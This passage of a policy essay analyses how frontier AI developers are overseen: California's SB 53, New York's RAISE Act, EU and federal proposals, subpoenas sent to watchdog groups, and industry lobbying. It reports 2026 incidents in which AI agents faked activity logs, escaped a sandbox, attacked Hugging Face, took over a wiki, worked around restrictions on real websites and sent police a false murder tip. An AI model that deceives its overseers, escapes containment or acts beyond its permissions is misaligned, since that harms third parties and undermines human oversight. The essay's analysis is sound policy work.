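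These are Rost's own ratings, offered as hypotheses for others to test. A critic could also object that endangering someone differs from being their master. A developer that releases a risky model may never interfere with any particular person's choices the way an employer can by giving a worker orders. But people exposed to a serious risk still depend on the developer's decisions, and most cannot avoid the risk by refusing to use its products. The argument is more persuasive for dangers that affect everyone than for an annoying chatbot that customers can stop using.

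California's lawsuit means that developers' power has some limits, but it gives affected people no control, because they still depend on the attorney general choosing to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, with most frontier developers, outsiders can ask questions, warn people or publish what they find, but cannot stop anything.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that groups need ways to contest developers' decisions together. Companies have preferred to consult the public. Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. These consultations can show what people want, but the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Existing appeals processes mostly handle individual complaints, such as those about removed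 social media posts, and a person with a small complaint rarely has the time or money to pursue it.

Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for effective challenges. People must be able to organise, power must be divided among bodies that can check one another, and outsiders need information that the company does not control. They suggest a right to request company records, like the right under freedom of information laws, with random audits of how companies handle the requests. They also want open criteria for taking part, because a company or government that decides whom to invite can leave out its critics.

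Cohen and Suzor are cautious about relying on lawsuits. Making it easier to sue helps only if there is a rule for the court to enforce, so outsiders also need a say when governments and companies write the rules. Their example of successful pressure is the response to Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used an automated system to claim that welfare recipients owed the government money. Complaints, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, a class action and official inquiries together exposed the scheme's errors and illegality.

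### Subpoenas to campaign groups

Campaign groups are vulnerable to pressure from the companies they challenge. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. The non-profits called them overly broad and said they looked like intimidation.

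One recipient was Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53 while the state legislature was considering it. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time. The request covered documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and its communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, said there were none.

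OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. The Decoder reports that he told critics that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable to ask whether Musk funded it.

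The demands on the Midas Project are harder to justify on those grounds. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). In an interview quoted by Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI had asked the group to name every former employee it had spoken to and every congressional office it had contacted, and to disclose what it had said to the former employees. Finding out who funds a group does not require a list of its sources. Whatever OpenAI intended, former employees are less likely to talk to a group that may have to hand over their names.

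OpenAI was still right that the public should know who pays for these groups. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, a prominent AI safety charity, $10 million in 2015, so a rival's money could be connected to AI campaigning. The Midas Project's choice of targets is some evidence that it is independent. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the group's findings, also criticises Google, Anthropic and Musk's company, xAI. It notes that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, then a week later released one that lied about 72% of the time.

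If groups that monitor AI developers publicly disclosed their large donations, developers would have answers to most legitimate questions without a subpoena. A judge could require a developer to show why it needs anything more, and could protect the names of confidential sources. The developer should also pay the group's legal costs if the judge rejects its demand, because a group with one employee cannot afford many legal disputes.

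### The six questions

| Question | A group suing under the Clean Water Act | The EU's scientific panel | A campaign group in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | Nobody. The group decides to sue | The European Commission selects the experts | Nobody |
| Who pays? | Donors and members, though a losing polluter may have to pay legal costs | The EU | Donors |
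| What can the watcher see without permission? | The polluter's public discharge reports | What the AI Office shares, plus public evidence. It can ask the Commission to request more | What developers and the state publish |
| Who can start an inquiry? | Someone with a concrete injury, after 60 days' notice | The panel can send an alert, but the Commission decides whether to investigate | The attorney general. The group can only ask |
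| What must follow a finding? | The court must decide a valid case, and can order penalties and compliance | The Commission must tell the AI Board, made up of member states, about any measures it takes. It need not take any | Nothing |
| Who checks the watcher? | The court, and the government through its own enforcement | The Commission, which also oversees conflicts of interest | Journalists, donors and rival groups |

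### A right to an answer, then a right to sue

A workable system could combine the British deadline with the American right to sue. A legislature would set public criteria for recognising several groups, including experience in the field and disclosure of their donors. No recognised group could take money from a competitor of the company it challenged. A court or parliamentary committee would judge applications, so that a minister could not exclude a critic.

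Recognised groups could see the regulator's files on a developer, with vetted staff handling the most sensitive ones under security rules. If a group presented evidence that the developer had broken a specific duty, the regulator would have 90 days to act or explain its refusal, or a week if a release was imminent. If the regulator missed the deadline or gave an unreasonable answer, the group could go to court.

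The court would decide narrow questions, such as whether a developer had assessed a model for loss of control as promised. It should not have to decide whether the model was safe, because that dispute would favour the side that could afford more experts. Each public duty should therefore produce a record that outsiders can compare with a clear requirement, just as they can compare discharge reports with limits on water pollution.

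American legislators would have to design the right around the Supreme Court's rules on standing. But state courts do not have to follow those rules, so a state could let recognised groups sue over breaches of its own AI law. California's unfair competition law once allowed anyone to sue on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over minor breaches. In 2004 voters restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property. A state could avoid most of that abuse by recognising only qualified groups and letting them sue only large developers.

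Money would remain a problem because groups with more donors could challenge more decisions. Ayres and Braithwaite mention a proposal to give every citizen a state-funded voucher to donate to a group of their choice. This would make the groups less dependent on rich donors but favour well-known organisations over specialists who understand AI. Making developers pay the costs of successful challenges would be a simpler start.

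SB 53 gives outsiders no right to challenge a developer. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so its effect depends heavily on what developers must tell the state and how willing the attorney general is to act on that information.

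## California's "trust but verify" law and the proposals that go further

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor.

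Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explain that legislators who act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. According to Singer and colleagues, it also empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The text of SB 53 supports what they say about trusting companies much better than what they say about verification.

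### What developers publish and report

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, such as how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

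When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model used only by the company's own staff needs no public report, but a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

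Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
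- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

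### Which clauses anyone verifies

| What SB 53 requires | Who sees it | Does anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | The public | Anyone can check that it covers the ten topics. Nobody has to judge whether it is adequate |
| Compliance with the framework | Mostly the company itself | Only if the attorney general investigates |
| A report on each released model | The public | Anyone can spot a missing part. Nobody has to repeat the tests |
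| An account of outside evaluators' involvement | The public | The evaluators could contradict a false account, if their contracts let them |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Nobody has to |
| Reports of critical incidents | The same office, in confidence | The office must review them. It may also review reports from the public |
| Reasons for any redactions | The public | The company must keep the original text for five years, but nobody has to read it |
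| No materially false or misleading statements | Whoever receives the statement | The attorney general has to prove a breach. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |

None of these clauses requires anyone to repeat a measurement, the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. ARI, an American advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

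The state even relies on developers to work out whether SB 53 applies to them, since outsiders cannot easily count the operations in a training run. The law partly accounts for this by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it recommends new thresholds each year, to consider whether anyone besides the developer could verify them.

In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, so California may be starting to build the "verify" half of "trust but verify".

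### What $1 million deters

Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping a safeguard that its framework promises. If a court treats this as one violation, the penalty is at most $1 million, so the developer still gains at least $19 million even if punishment is certain. The state would have to prove 21 violations to make the breach unprofitable, or 81 if the chance of punishment were 25%.

SB 53 does not define how to count violations. A court that counted each day separately could impose $30 million in penalties for a month's breach, which would be enough in this example if punishment were certain. A court could also decide that one broken promise is one violation, however long the breach lasts.

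An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the state would have needed three violations to impose it. A developer that breaches the law can also face bad publicity and legal action under other laws, such as those California used to sue OpenAI in November.

### Incidents in 2026 that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53's reporting rules. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

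The closest category is a model that deceives its developer. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The deception would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, so Snow's answer was defensible. But Snow gave it six days before the outside investigators finished their visits to OpenAI, when the state had little besides the company's account to rely on.

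In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI confirmed its role and said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, already included a section on reporting critical incidents to outsiders. A voluntary reporting standard will change little if OpenAI still decides which incidents meet it.

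Anthropic volunteered more in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

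A false tip that hurt nobody falls outside SB 53. Even if the law covered it, the 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices at once. Developers should have to state when an incident happened as well as when they found it, which would expose slow detection. The police needed to know that the murder tip was false sooner than state officials did, so developers should also have to warn affected outsiders immediately.

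In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed covering conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. The proposal is useful but too narrow. It closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, which had just embarrassed OpenAI, but probably not the Philadelphia tip, which seems to have involved no break-in.

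Voluntary disclosure also makes candid companies look worse than silent ones. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, and Meta soon did the same. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other developers had no such incidents or did not disclose them.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, and considers both compulsory reporting above a threshold and voluntary reporting, including of near misses. AI oversight needs both kinds of reporting. Developers should have to report any unauthorised action by a model on someone else's system, whether or not it caused harm. Engineers could report near misses at their company to an body that cannot punish them, as pilots do to NASA.

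### Would anything still work if the developer lied?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses SB 53's thresholds and much of its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they happened or having good reason to believe they did. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the Act, and large developers will pay its costs. Developers need the office's agreement to change the quarterly schedule for reporting on internal use, whereas California lets them set a different schedule themselves.

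New York's office can make rules requiring more information, but most of it will still come from the developer, so a convincing lie could get through. Permanent staff who read every company's reports may notice inconsistencies. Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one, so the fines for eight violations would exceed the $20 million gain if punishment were certain.

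The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to send the AI Office reports on their most capable models and, in many cases, to use outside evaluators of their own choosing. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Next Web points out that the takeover of the wiki does not fit neatly into the code's categories.

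A developer could lie in any of these reports. But the AI Act behind the code lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, which does not depend on the developer's honesty. The Commission still has to know that the model exists and decide to evaluate it. The fines are also much larger. A company with a turnover of $30 billion could face a fine of $900 million, so even a 2.3% chance of the full fine would outweigh a $20 million gain.

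The White House's framework of August 2026 is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could simply decline to take part.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Even if a developer lied under the act, the government's evaluations could reveal a danger, at least in models the government knew about.

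Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which gets no approval if it provides no evidence. But unless officials run their own tests, a developer might still get approval with false evidence, much as Boeing got its certificate for the 737 MAX. Approval before release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

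The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would work best if a developer lied. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could compare what managers tell them with what they see. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. A victim like Hugging Face can detect an intrusion without the developer's help, though it might struggle to prove whose model was responsible. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, so a president could probably replace its head with someone more obliging.

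California's legislators introduced a further package of AI bills on 7 December 2026, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is backing a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for improving AI with AI (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). An independent party would have to verify the companies' monthly safety reports.

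Independent verification could catch a lie if the companies do not choose the verifiers. The limit on computing power would be harder to police. Inspectors can count chips and the hours they run, but a developer could label a self-improvement experiment as ordinary product research.

### The case for starting with trust

A state government has few people who understand frontier models, and the models change faster than legislators can amend a law. Officials who wrote detailed testing rules in 2025 might well have overlooked the danger that agents would break out of a test and attack another company. Developers would then have spent time passing outdated tests. If companies choose their own methods, legislators can see several before they require any. Singer and colleagues also regard SB 53 as a first step, and want California to strengthen outside evaluation and get fuller reports of serious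 incidents.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, and lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as well as bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California's law, SB 53, has already had some benefit, because it let the Midas Project compare OpenAI's published promises with its safety reports.

A state can let companies choose their methods without taking their word for the results. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported all of them, without knowing which tests are best. The state can hire people with the expertise to do this, and New York has already made developers pay for its new office.

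Trust is an especially weak basis for a law meant to produce evidence. If companies leave out their most worrying results, legislators will conclude that the risks are low and write the next law accordingly. Or they may stop believing the reports, as Gujarat's regulator did.

California nearly started with a law that required more verification. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He has an obvious interest in that claim because he wrote the bill, and an audit would have helped only if the auditor had asked which tests OpenAI's monitoring left out.

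### Lobbying, elections and jobs

Companies can also weaken oversight while legislators are still writing the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty, limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential. Without the limit to actual harm, some of the incidents in 2026 might have been reportable.

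Something similar happened in New York, showing that a weak law in one state can become the industry's preferred text in the next. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, and the compromise adopted much of California's wording (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki.

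This does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Governors have their own reasons to avoid driving away a growing industry, and Wiener still called SB 53 "meaningful and impactful" after the attack on Hugging Face. But the changes have a fairly clear direction and match what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

AI companies and their investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

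Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so the results show that the industry's money could not buy a friendly Congress in a bad year, but reveal little about what it might do in a close one. Money from the pro-safety side can create dependence too. Mission Local reports that Wiener's campaign for Congress benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

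People also move between the companies and the bodies that advise on regulating them. The Carnegie report discloses its contributors' new jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 state report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the Carnegie report who earlier proposed private certifiers for AI, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which needs people who understand frontier models.

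These moves are not evidence that anyone slanted the report's advice to please a future employer. But people who design a law may later work for the companies it covers, so they have reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Governments could require experts who draft AI laws to disclose job talks with developers and to wait a year before joining one. They would also have to pay enough that a good specialist might stay.

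### The six questions

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | The governor appoints the head of the Office of Emergency Services. Voters elect the attorney general | The governor appoints the financial regulator's head, with the state Senate's consent. Voters elect the attorney general |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Large developers, through compulsory charges |
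| What can the watcher see without permission? | What developers publish or submit. The attorney general can subpoena more during an investigation | Much the same, though the new office can require further reports |
| Who can start an inquiry? | The attorney general. The public can report incidents | The attorney general or the new office. The public can report incidents |
| What must follow a finding? | The Office of Emergency Services must review a developer's incident report. No penalty is automatic | The new office must review it. No penalty is automatic |
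| Who checks the watcher? | The legislature, using yearly anonymised summaries from 2027. The public cannot request the reports | The legislature, using similar summaries from 2028. The public cannot request the reports |

California could add real verification without writing technical standards. Every quarter, the Office of Emergency Services could pick a few claims at random from each large developer's reports and demand the logs, test results and unredacted passages behind them. A developer would not know in advance which claims it had to prove. The office would need a legal right to those records, staff who can read them, and a penalty that grows with the company's revenue.
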